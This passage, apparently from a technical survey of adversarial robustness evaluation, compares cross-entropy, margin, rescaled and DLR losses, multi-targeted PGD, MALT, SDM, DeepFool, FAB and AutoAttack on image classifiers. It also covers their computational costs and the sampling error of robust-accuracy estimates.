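| Probability of the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| Model's answer | Right | Wrong |

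Version 1 scores better on cross-entropy, but it fails because it spreads the probability over nine wrong classes, and none of them becomes more probable than the correct one. The margin loss ranks the two versions correctly.

This problem affects a small share of images. On three CIFAR-10 models, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a margin loss, succeeded on between 190 and 202 images where PGD with cross-entropy failed. The reverse happens about as often. On a ResNet-34, both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and Carlini and Wagner's alone on another 1.57%.

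More steps or restarts can't always fix this, because the input with the highest cross-entropy loss may still be classified correctly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives an example with a two-dimensional input that starts at (0, −1) and may move up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest after a move of 0.8 straight up, where the classifier is still correct. A diagonal move of the same length, about 0.57 along each axis, produces an error, and a search based on the margin finds it.

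### When the gradient disappears

Cross-entropy has another weakness caused by computer arithmetic. If the model assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, every p_i in the gradient formula is close to zero, and so is the gradient. A defender can cause this without making the model more robust. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does not change the model's predictions, but in the toy example it increases the gap between cat and dog from 0.3 to 300. Dog's probability becomes about 10^−130, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero for every pixel, so PGD has no direction to follow.

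Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a defended CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every input value, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, which again left the model's answers unchanged, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. The margin loss avoids the exponentials that cause this problem, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein also proposed a scale-invariant loss, which a later section describes.

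Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before every step, choosing the scale that minimises the rounding error in the most important part of the gradient. They ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss, using the same step sizes. The table shows accuracy under attack for three of their CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. TRADES is a training method that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

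| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Rescaled cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.27% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% |

For the first model, the choice of loss changes the measured accuracy by 39 points, and rescaling removes almost all of that gap. The gap was due to arithmetic and had little to do with which classes the attack aimed for. No loss is a complete remedy, since all three figures for MMA training are at least seven points above the model's 39.76% in the RobustBench ranking.

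The margin loss isn't reliably better than ordinary cross-entropy. It reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy did on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested at 8/255, but less on all five of their MNIST models.

### Multi-targeted search, step by step

The methods described so far use one loss for the whole search. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) proposed changing the loss at each restart, so that each run targets a different wrong class. For one image, this multi-targeted search works as follows.

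1. List the wrong classes to try. The full version lists all K − 1 of them.
2. Take a class t from the list.
3. Run PGD on z_t − z_y from a random starting point.
4. Check the model's answer along the way. If it is wrong, stop and count a success, even if the answer isn't t.
5. If the run ends without an error, restart. After a set number of restarts, move on to the next class.

The image counts towards accuracy under attack only if every run for every class fails.

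Gowal and colleagues replaced the sign of the gradient with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each step to recent gradients. They started with a step size of 0.1 and cut it to 0.01 halfway through the run, then to 0.001 after three quarters.

The search takes (steps × restarts × classes) gradient computations per image, which is a lot when there are many classes. Gowal and colleagues therefore also tested targeting only the T wrong classes with the highest logits. With T = 1, an attack on the toy photograph would target only "dog". On three of four CIFAR-10 models, targeting just the top two wrong classes lowered accuracy significantly more than ordinary PGD did with the same amount of computation.

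### Why a single search can climb the wrong way

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage of separate runs with a linear classifier that has one input value and three classes. Suppose the correct class is 0, the attacker may change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the logit differences are

z₁ − z₀ = 0.5δ − 1 and z₂ − z₀ = −2δ − 1.

The difference for class 1 rises as δ increases but reaches only −0.5 at δ = 1, so class 1 isn't reachable. The difference for class 2 rises as δ decreases, passing zero at δ = −0.5 and reaching +1 at δ = −1, so class 2 is reachable.

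The margin loss is the larger of the two differences. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. A run that starts to the left of zero climbs towards class 2 and finds the error. A run that starts to the right climbs towards class 1, stops at δ = 1 and fails, because moving back towards class 2 would at first lower the loss. With a random start, each run succeeds half the time, so at least one of two independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

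A pair of targeted runs, one for class 1 and one for class 2, always succeeds. The run for class 1 moves right and fails, but the run for class 2 follows z₂ − z₀, which slopes the same way everywhere, so it moves left from any starting point and finds the error.

Cross-entropy does better than the margin loss in this case because it uses both slopes, and class 2's slope is four times as steep. It leads the search the wrong way only when class 1 is more than four times as probable as class 2, which happens at δ above about 0.55. With cross-entropy, two random starts succeed about 95% of the time.

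In a harder version of the example, the slopes that lead to the error cover only a small part of the range, and two random starts on the margin loss find it 25% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need 21 random starts for a 95% chance of success, compared with two targeted runs, one for each wrong class.

Gowal and colleagues then drew a million random linear classifiers of this kind. When an error existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time, and multi-targeted search always found it. PGD failed only when just one of the two wrong classes was reachable, and in those cases it succeeded 92.39% of the time. Separate targeted runs should therefore help most on images with few reachable classes, and a model that resists attacks well is likely to have many such images.

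### When the method is guaranteed to work

Gowal and colleagues prove that multi-targeted search needs only one run per wrong class, K − 1 in total, to find the best possible attack if the model is locally linear and the allowed region is convex. A model is locally linear if every logit is a linear function of the image within the budget. The region is convex if a straight line between any two allowed images stays inside it.

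The proof depends on the fact that an attacker can take two maxima in either order:

max over x′ of [ max over t of (z_t − z_y) ] = max over t of [ max over x′ of (z_t − z_y) ].

The left side is the highest margin loss anywhere in the allowed region. On the right side, the attacker finds the highest value for each class separately and keeps the largest. This equation holds for every model, linear or not, so searching one class at a time never excludes an error.

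Each separate search maximizes a linear function over a convex region. The function slopes the same way everywhere, so gradient ascent can't get stuck below the maximum. The margin loss has no such guarantee, even for a linear model, because it is the largest of several linear functions. It has valleys where two wrong classes tie, and a run can end at a lower peak on the wrong side of a valley. Cross-entropy is also convex for a linear model and can trap a run in the same way.

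The guarantee fails if the allowed region isn't convex, even for a linear model. Gowal and colleagues give an example with two input values and three classes, where the best attack lies in the top right corner of an irregular region. For one position of the input, a run on the margin loss reaches that corner from more starting points than the targeted runs do. If the input shifts slightly, the targeted runs do better. In a linear model, a targeted run always moves in one direction, so the edge of the region can block it. A run on the margin loss changes direction when a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one, which can help it get past the edge or cause it to get stuck.

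The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets that benchmarks use are both convex, but the counterexample still matters for deep networks. A network's last layer is usually linear, and its inputs are the values that the earlier layers compute. The earlier layers can map the convex set of allowed images to a non-convex set of these values, and then no theorem guarantees which search will do better.

The method's success on real networks thus depends on how close to linear they are. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) measured the largest gap, within the budget, between a CIFAR-10 network's loss and its linear approximation. The gap was on the order of 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two PGD steps, and on the order of 0.1 for those trained against four or more. Networks trained against the longer attacks are therefore much closer to the theorem's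 conditions than one might expect of deep networks.

### Results with equal computation

Gowal and colleagues compared ordinary PGD with multi-targeted search on three published models, giving both methods the same number of gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 180,000 steps per image. Ordinary PGD used 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, while multi-targeted search used 20 restarts of the same length for each of the nine wrong classes. On MNIST, the limit was ten times as high. The table shows accuracy under attack.

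| Model | Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary PGD | Multi-targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On test sets of 10,000 images each, multi-targeted search found a net 46 and 63 more errors than ordinary PGD on the CIFAR-10 models and 22 fewer on the MNIST model. The differences are small, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to multi-targeted search, because Gowal and colleagues kept its settings fixed while tuning the losses, optimisers and step sizes of ordinary PGD for each model.

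On MNIST, tuning mattered more than the choice of search. A PGD attack had left accuracy at 89.62% in the MNIST Challenge. Gowal and colleagues tuned that attack and lowered accuracy to 89.03% with the same numbers of steps and restarts. This 0.59-point drop is more than twice the gap between the two searches in the table.

Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal on MNIST to the shape of the model. The gradients of its logits varied a great deal within the perturbation budget, which suggests that the model is far from linear and has many separate peaks, so an attacker gains more from extra random starts than from a different loss. To test this, they trained a much smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly. With equal computation, multi-targeted search was the stronger attack on the small network, reducing accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for ordinary PGD. It was weaker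 on a larger network trained in the same way, where it reduced accuracy to 92.96%, compared with 91.98% for PGD. With nine times as many restarts, multi-targeted search came within 0.1 points of ordinary PGD on the larger network. These results fit the explanation, but they come from only three MNIST networks.

### Larger gaps with unequal computation

Two other papers from 2019 report much larger differences. Qin and colleagues attacked four CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. The untargeted attack started from 20 points and took 200 steps from each to increase the margin loss. The multi-targeted attack used 20 starting points and 200 steps for every wrong class, so it used about nine times as much computation.

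| Training method | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted search | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% | 5.47 |
| Local linearity (LLR) | 54.95% | 52.81% | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% | 1.12 |
| CURE | 47.69% | 45.51% | 2.18 |

The network with ordinary adversarial training falls from first place to third. A reader who saw only the untargeted column would have chosen the wrong network. No fixed correction would have helped, because the drops range from about one point to more than five.

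The LLR result is compatible with Gowal and colleagues' theorem, under which multi-targeted search should do well on linear models, because the theorem is about models with linear logits. LLR, Qin and colleagues' method, instead trains a network so that its cross-entropy loss is nearly linear around each image. A network with linear logits can still have valleys in its loss, but a nearly linear loss has few, so a single untargeted run is already close to the best attack. Qin and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that weak attacks are often enough to evaluate their networks.

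Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found a similar drop on a deep CIFAR-10 network they had trained with additional unlabelled images. Its accuracy was 63.65% under a simple 20-step attack, 61.10% under untargeted PGD, and 56.30% under multi-targeted search. The last two attacks used 200 steps and 20 restarts, but multi-targeted search again repeated that full set for each class.

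The extra computation probably doesn't explain most of this gap. When Uesato and colleagues looked for the strongest untargeted attack, they also tried 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. This attack could take up to 100,000 steps per image, nearly three times the 36,000 of the multi-targeted search, but it did slightly worse than the 20 restarts of 200 steps. Gowal and colleagues also found that ordinary PGD stopped improving on their CIFAR-10 models as they added restarts.

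Uesato and colleagues also examined images on which only the multi-targeted search had succeeded. For four of them, they plotted the untargeted loss around the original image. The surface was fairly smooth, but across much of the allowed region it sloped away from the error, much as in the one-dimensional example. In some other cases, the final loss varied between restarts, which suggests gradient masking. For most images, however, all restarts ended at nearly the same loss. An evaluator who takes such agreement as a sign that PGD has found the best attack will usually be right, but here would have missed errors on almost 5% of the test images.

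The three papers aren't independent, because they share several authors at DeepMind. But Croce and Hein of the University of Tübingen also built targeted runs into AutoAttack. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the best CIFAR-10 models keep more than 75% accuracy at the same budget.

### Choosing better targets

A search restricted to the classes with the highest logits assumes that those classes are the easiest to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, show that this can be wrong even for a linear model. The ℓ2 distance from an image to the point where class i overtakes the correct class is

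(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_i − ∇z_y‖.

The numerator is the gap the attacker must close, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes as the image changes. In the toy example, dog's gap is 0.3 and ship's is 3.6. If dog's gap closes at a rate of 0.2 per unit of distance and ship's at a rate of 4, then dog is 1.5 units away and ship is 0.9. An attack that targets the wrong class with the highest logit would choose dog, even though ship is closer. For an ℓ∞ budget, the same reasoning applies with the sum of the absolute gradient differences in the denominator.

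The MALT attack calculates this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs a targeted attack on each of the nine that rank best. It relies on the network being close enough to linear for the ranking to stay roughly valid all the way to the adversarial example. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack had failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

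Such cases are rare. Across nine CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.07 points compared with AutoAttack, and on one model it made no difference. Choosing targets by their logits therefore misses very little on these models. MALT's main benefit is speed. It took about a fifth of the time on ImageNet, mostly because it leaves out AutoAttack's other attacks. Ranking more classes didn't help. When Melamed and colleagues scored all of the ImageNet classes for one model, accuracy under attack stayed at 59.84%.

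### Getting more from a single run

Other recent work tries to match several targeted runs with one improved untargeted run. Yu and colleagues' rescaled cross-entropy reduced the TRADES model's accuracy to 53.27% in 100 steps. Gowal and colleagues had attacked what appears to be the same published model at almost the same perturbation budget, using up to 180,000 steps per attack. Ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 53.70%, and multi-targeted search reduced it to 53.07%. A single short run with a better loss and step sizes thus closed about two thirds of the gap between the two older attacks. Some of multi-targeted search's advantage in 2019 evidently came from weaknesses in the untargeted attacks of the time.

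Liu and colleagues' attack, SDM, splits a run into stages and changes the loss between them. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages lower the probabilities of competing classes, one rank at a time, so that the strongest wrong class can overtake the correct one. SDM never fixes a target in advance, but it addresses the problem in their two-version example, where the probability was spread too thinly. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) divides each run into two stages and returns to large steps at the start of the second.

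Liu and colleagues tested SDM on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 with four defences, at 8/255. Its average untargeted success rate, which appears to include images that the model misclassified before the attack, was 54.3%. PGD with cross-entropy reached 49.3% and Carlini and Wagner's attack 52.5%, all with 500 steps. An existing loss therefore gives about three of SDM's five points over PGD. SDM's advantage also depends heavily on the defence. It beat PGD by 2.2 points on the network with standard adversarial training and by 6.0 on one trained with a method called MART.

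SDM was still weaker than AutoAttack, which includes targeted runs, by an average of 0.25 points across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it used 15–20% of the computation. Liu and colleagues didn't compare SDM with multi-targeted search alone using the same amount of computation, so their results don't show whether one well-designed untargeted run can replace a separate run for each class.

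## Why large test sets are usually attacked without a target

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack needs about a thousandth of the computation of a test that tries every wrong class. But it needs nearly the same amount as an attack with one random target per image, so computation only partly explains why benchmarks rarely use targets. An untargeted test also requires fewer decisions beforehand, and its result is easier to compare with clean accuracy.

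### Attacking images in batches

Evaluators run attacks on graphics processors (GPUs), which work fastest when they do the same calculation on many inputs at once, so they attack images in batches. With 32 images in a batch, one step of untargeted PGD works like this:

1. The network processes all 32 altered images in one forward pass and returns 32 sets of logits.
2. The program drops any image that the network now misclassifies and can put a new image in its place.
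3. It computes the loss of each image from that image's own correct class and adds up the losses.
4. A single backward pass gives the gradient of this sum with respect to every pixel in the batch. A pixel affects only the loss of its own image, so each image gets the same gradient as if the program had attacked it alone.
5. Each image moves along its own gradient and returns to its own allowed region.

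The fourth step works only if the network treats each image separately. During training, many networks rescale their internal values using averages over the batch, so evaluators have to switch to fixed averages before they attack.

Batching saves time, but the number of calculations stays the same. A convenient unit is the gradient evaluation, meaning one forward and one backward pass for one image. PGD needs one per step, so the cost of a test is at most

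images × steps × restarts × targets,

where an untargeted attack counts as one target. Black-box attacks compute no gradients, and evaluators count their cost in queries to the model instead.

### The cost of 50,000 images

The table applies this formula to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 100 steps, no restarts and no early stopping. The times are rough estimates for one consumer graphics card.

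| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 5 million | 1.1 hours |
| One random target per image | 5 million | 1.1 hours |
| Nine targets per image | 45 million | 9.6 hours |
| All 999 wrong classes | 5 billion | 44 days |

The times come from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. On an RTX 3090, 100 steps of untargeted PGD against Swin-B, an ImageNet model, took 766 seconds for what appear to be 10,000 images, or about 1,300 gradient evaluations per second if every image ran for all 100 steps. AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds, 29 times as long. At that speed, a million images would take 26 days per model and more than four months for the study's five models, which agrees with the paper's own estimate of several months.

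A test on ImageNet's own images might take longer than the table suggests. Swin-B kept its original answer on only 22% of the timed images, so the program could have saved a lot of work if it dropped images after the first error. On ImageNet, the same attack leaves the model's accuracy at 57%, so it would run for all 100 steps on more of the images.

### Fifty GPUs for several days

Qin and colleagues left multi-targeted search out of their ImageNet results because looping over all the labels could take "up to several days even on 50 GPUs". This estimate is probably for far fewer images than the 50,000 in the full validation set, because they evaluated their ImageNet models on only the first 1,000. Their attacks used 200 steps from each of 20 starting points, so targeting all 999 wrong classes would take about 4 billion gradient evaluations for 1,000 images and 200 billion for the full set.

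If "several days" means three, each of the 50 GPUs performed about 300 gradient evaluations per second. The RTX 3090 ran about four times as fast, although the models differ and early stopping may account for part of the gap. At that speed, 50 RTX 3090s would still need about 17 hours for Qin and colleagues' test.

Changes in practice have reduced computing time far more than faster hardware has. Evaluators now usually target only a few of the highest-scoring wrong classes. AutoAttack uses nine, which alone cuts the work by a factor of 111. Evaluators also tend to use fewer restarts. With nine targets and one 100-step run each, 1,000 images take 900,000 gradient evaluations, less than a four-thousandth of 4 billion, and the RTX 3090 can finish them in about 12 minutes. Evaluators seem to lose little accuracy this way, since Melamed and colleagues found no further errors when they ranked all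 of ImageNet's classes instead of the top 100.

### One target costs no more than none

Targeted testing takes a lot of computation when it covers many targets. A single targeted run computes one loss per image and follows one gradient, just as an untargeted run does. Qin and colleagues attacked their ImageNet models both without a target and with one random target per image, using the same numbers of steps and restarts. They omitted only the attack that covered every label.

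An evaluator can estimate the average targeted success rate without trying all 999 targets for each image. One random target per image gives the same expected result with 5 million gradient evaluations instead of 5 billion. Only some questions require every target, such as which wrong class is hardest to reach from each image, or exactly how many classes are reachable.

Early stopping gives untargeted tests a further advantage, because the attack can finish with an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. An attack targeting "ship" has to continue until the model outputs "ship" or the steps run out.

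The difference is larger when there are several targets. A multi-targeted search can stop at the first error on an image and skip the remaining runs, as Gowal and colleagues note in their pseudocode. An evaluator who wants the average targeted success rate over all targets has to run every target, because an attack that gets an image classified as "dog" may or may not be able to get it classified as "ship".

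Untargeted tests with early stopping take more computation on more robust models, because the attack runs through every step on each image where it fails. The leading CIFAR-10 model withstands AutoAttack on about three quarters of the test images, so stopping early can save at most a quarter of the work of a fixed-length attack on that model. On an undefended model, the attack succeeds on nearly every image within a few steps, so stopping early can save almost all of the work.

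*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) also saves computation by dropping images that look hard to attack and spending the remaining steps on the others. If the dropped images count as correct, the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it may be a looser one.

Early stopping isn't always appropriate. Some classifiers include a random component and can give different answers for the same image, so a single error is weak evidence that the attack works. Croce and Hein tested such classifiers five times on each set of altered images and averaged the results. An attack that looks for the smallest change also has to continue after its first success.

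### Fewer decisions, and a familiar scale

An untargeted test needs only the images, their correct labels and an attack. A targeted test also needs a rule for choosing the targets, and the rule affects the result, as it did in Li and Yu's experiment. If the targets are random, the evaluators must share the random seed or the list of targets so that others can repeat the test exactly. They must also decide how to handle clean images that the model already assigns to the target class.

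Even a simple rule for choosing targets needs exceptions. If an evaluator chose "dog" as the target for every CIFAR-10 test image, the target would be the correct label for 1,000 of the 10,000 images. The evaluator would have to leave those images out or give them another target.

An untargeted test can work without human labels. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* used a million web images that had captions but no ImageNet labels. It treated the model's prediction on each clean image as correct and counted any change in prediction as a successful attack. The paper calls the share of unchanged predictions relative robustness. This is a weaker measure than robust accuracy because it counts a wrong prediction as robust if the attack doesn't change it.

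Robust accuracy under an untargeted attack is also on the same scale as clean accuracy. The two are equal at a budget of zero, and at any larger budget the difference between them is the share of images that the attack made the model misclassify.

A targeted success rate has no such link to clean accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images. A target chosen at random from the nine wrong classes would therefore match the model's answer on about 0.7% of all images before any attack. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives 99.3%, which is a poor measure of how often the model is right.

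These advantages matter most for a public ranking, where many research groups have to produce comparable results. The operator of a malware scanner benefits less from them because he or she already knows that "benign" is the label to worry about. A targeted test then takes about as much work as an untargeted one and is more relevant.

### Targets in attack software

In attack software, a single setting can determine whether an attack is targeted. The tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* for SecML-Torch, a library of attacks, uses the same PGD code for both kinds. If the user sets the target to "None", the attack raises the loss for the correct class. Setting it to 5, the number for "dog" in CIFAR-10, makes the attack lower the loss for "dog" instead.

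The tutorial reports accuracy after the untargeted attack, but the share of images classified as "dog" after the targeted one. It also raises the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 and the number of steps from 5 to 10 for the targeted attack, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two goals.

The choice of software can matter too. The tutorial runs each attack with three implementations of PGD on the same five images. In the targeted case, two of them got all five images classified as "dog", and the third succeeded on only one. Five images are too few to rank the implementations, but an evaluator who used only the third might have concluded that the target was hard to reach.

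Some attacks have no targeted setting. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents an older library, lists DeepFool as working only without a target.

### When an untargeted step costs more

DeepFool is also an exception to the rule that an untargeted step costs no more than a targeted one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed it to find a small change that alters the model's answer, without a fixed budget. For an image with current class y, it works as follows:

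1. For every other class k, compute the gap z_y − z_k and the gradient of z_k − z_y with respect to the image.
2. Treat the logits as linear and estimate the distance to each class's boundary by dividing the gap by the length of the gradient.
3. Move the image to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. Repeat from the new position until the model's answer changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then enlarge the total change by 2% so that the image ends up clearly across the boundary.

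MALT ranks its targets with the same distance formula as DeepFool, but it computes the distances once per image, while DeepFool computes them at every step.

PGD with cross-entropy combines the scores of all classes into a single loss before the backward pass, so it needs only one gradient per step. DeepFool compares the classes by their gradients, so it needs a separate gradient for each class, and its computation grows in proportion to K, the number of classes.

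The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) has the same problem. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) improved on DeepFool by keeping each step close to the original image. When FAB finds a change that causes an error, it undoes a tenth of that change and searches again for a smaller one.

FAB can save computation when there are few classes. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so a single run estimates robust accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a new run for each. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093 seconds. PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds for five budgets, or about 6,400 seconds each. FAB was therefore faster for computing a full curve of accuracy against budget, although PGD was faster for a single budget.

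With 1,000 classes, memory alone is a serious obstacle. An ImageNet model that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. One gradient for each class comes to about 150 million numbers per image, or 600 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. For a batch of 32 images, these gradients would take 19 gigabytes, most of the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 3090. The gradients for a CIFAR-10 image take only about 0.12 megabytes.

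Croce and Hein's solution was a targeted version of FAB. It fixes one wrong class t for the whole run and computes only the gradient of z_t − z_y, so the computation per step no longer depends on the number of classes K. The first run targets the wrong class with the highest score, and each restart moves on to the next one. The test is still untargeted because any misclassification counts as a success, but here giving the search a target reduces the computation needed.

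Targeted FAB takes less computation than untargeted FAB and often finds more errors. When Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, they compared untargeted FAB with five restarts to targeted FAB with nine target classes. On 22 of 24 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the targeted version left lower accuracy, by as much as 4.7 points. On MNIST, it did worse on eight of nine models, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. They gave no comparison for ImageNet or CIFAR-100 because the untargeted version didn't scale to so many classes.

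DeepFool can also run faster by considering fewer classes, and the CleverHans version has a setting for this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues may have done something similar when they timed the attack on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet model. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, compared with 80 for the fast gradient sign method, which computes a single gradient. If DeepFool had computed 1,000 separate gradients at every step, the difference would have been far more than tenfold.

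### Testing on fewer images

Evaluators can also save computation by attacking only part of the test set. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images to test AutoAttack, and Gowal and colleagues reported clean accuracy on the first 1,000. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) used 128 images for quick checks and 1,024 for detailed results, which still took several hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images per model, at several budgets.

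A smaller sample makes the result less precise. If a model classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly under attack, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

Croce and Hein measured 27.6% accuracy for an ImageNet ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 4/255. With n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.276 × 0.724 / 1,000) = 0.0141, or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the model's accuracy under the same attack on a very large set of similar images is probably between 24.8% and 30.4%. The table shows how the margin changes with sample size.

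| Images attacked | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.0 | ±7.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | ±0.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | ±0.4 |

A sample of 128 images is enough to show that a defence has failed completely, but not to rank two similar models. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images, and therefore about four times the computation.

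Comparisons between two models are more precise when both are tested on the same images. Suppose one model classifies 276 of 1,000 images correctly under attack and another classifies 300 correctly. If each model were tested on a separate sample, the 2.4-point difference would have a margin of error of ±4.0 points and could easily be due to chance. If the images are the same, only those on which the models differ matter. If the first model alone is right on 38 images and the second alone on 62, the margin shrinks to ±2.0 points, and the second model is probably more robust. With 138 and 162 such images, the margin is ±3.4 points, and it is unclear which model is more robust.

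These margins cover only sampling error. An attack also misses some of the model's errors, which makes measured accuracy too high however many images the evaluator uses. A strong attack on a small sample can therefore be the better choice. On the same 1,000 images, an untargeted version of one of Croce and Hein's attacks left their ResNet-50 with 32.0% accuracy after five restarts, while a version with nine targets left 27.7%. With the compute used for those nine targeted runs, an evaluator could have made one untargeted run on 9,000 images and reduced the margin to about ±1 point. But the measured accuracy would probably have been 32% or higher, more than four points above the targeted result.

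The choice of images can affect measured robustness more than sampling error does. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* uses a million web images, which brings the sampling margin below 0.1 points. Yet the relative robustness of five leading ImageNet models fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on the web images, and the models' ranking changed. The paper acknowledges a mismatch between the two collections. Many of the web images may show nothing that belongs to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, in which case a model's original prediction was little more than a guess and easy to change.

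## What AutoAttack and RobustBench run

AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020 so that every evaluator could test a defence with the same settings. Two of the attacks are targeted, meaning that each run aims at a chosen wrong class. Any misclassification still counts as a success, so AutoAttack's score is an upper bound on untargeted robust accuracy. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on the classifiers it ranks and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack.

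### Four attacks in order

| Order | Attack | Aim of each run | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD on cross-entropy | Away from the correct class | 1 run of 100 steps |
| 2 | APGD on the targeted DLR loss | Towards one wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | Towards one wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| 4 | Square Attack (black-box) | Any wrong class | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

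The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. An image that withstands every attack goes through 1,900 gradient steps, 1,800 of them targeted, and then 5,000 black-box queries.

APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16 brightness levels when the budget is 8, and adds some momentum from the previous step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search returns to the best point found so far. This lets it explore the whole allowed region with large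 steps before refining the best result with small ones.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy more than any of the six on 32 of the models. The models' average accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the strongest of the six. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average much further, to 48.53%.

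The third attack, targeted FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error and succeeds if the change it finds is within the budget. Square Attack uses random search and only the model's output scores, so it can work on models whose gradients are unreliable for the other three attacks.

Croce and Hein modified AutoAttack for classifiers with a random component. They ran APGD only with untargeted losses, averaged 20 gradients at each step, and dropped FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. An AutoAttack score for a randomised model therefore involves no targeted attacks.

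### What the denominator in the DLR loss does

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin loss by another difference between logits. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)), with the maximum taken over all i ≠ y.

For the toy photograph with logits 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and 0.5 for ship, the DLR loss is −0.3/3.6, or about −0.08. If a defender multiplies all the logits by 1,000, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but the DLR loss stays the same because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged.

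The denominator also affects the direction of the search. Suppose the ship logit were 3.8, level with dog. The margin loss would still be −0.3, but DLR would fall to −0.3/0.3 = −1, its lowest possible value. DLR is higher when one wrong class is close to the correct one and the third class is far behind, so the search moves towards images with that pattern. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only if the model is wrong.

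The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with that of the target class t and changes the denominator:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2).

The old denominator would fail whenever the target ranked third. With "ship" as the target, the loss would be −(4.1 − 0.5)/(4.1 − 0.5) = −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as cat remained first and ship third, so the search would have no gradient to follow. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator prevents this. If the toy model had a fourth class, "frog", with a logit of −0.5, the loss for ship would be −3.6/4.1, or about −0.88, and it would rise as the ship logit approached the cat logit.

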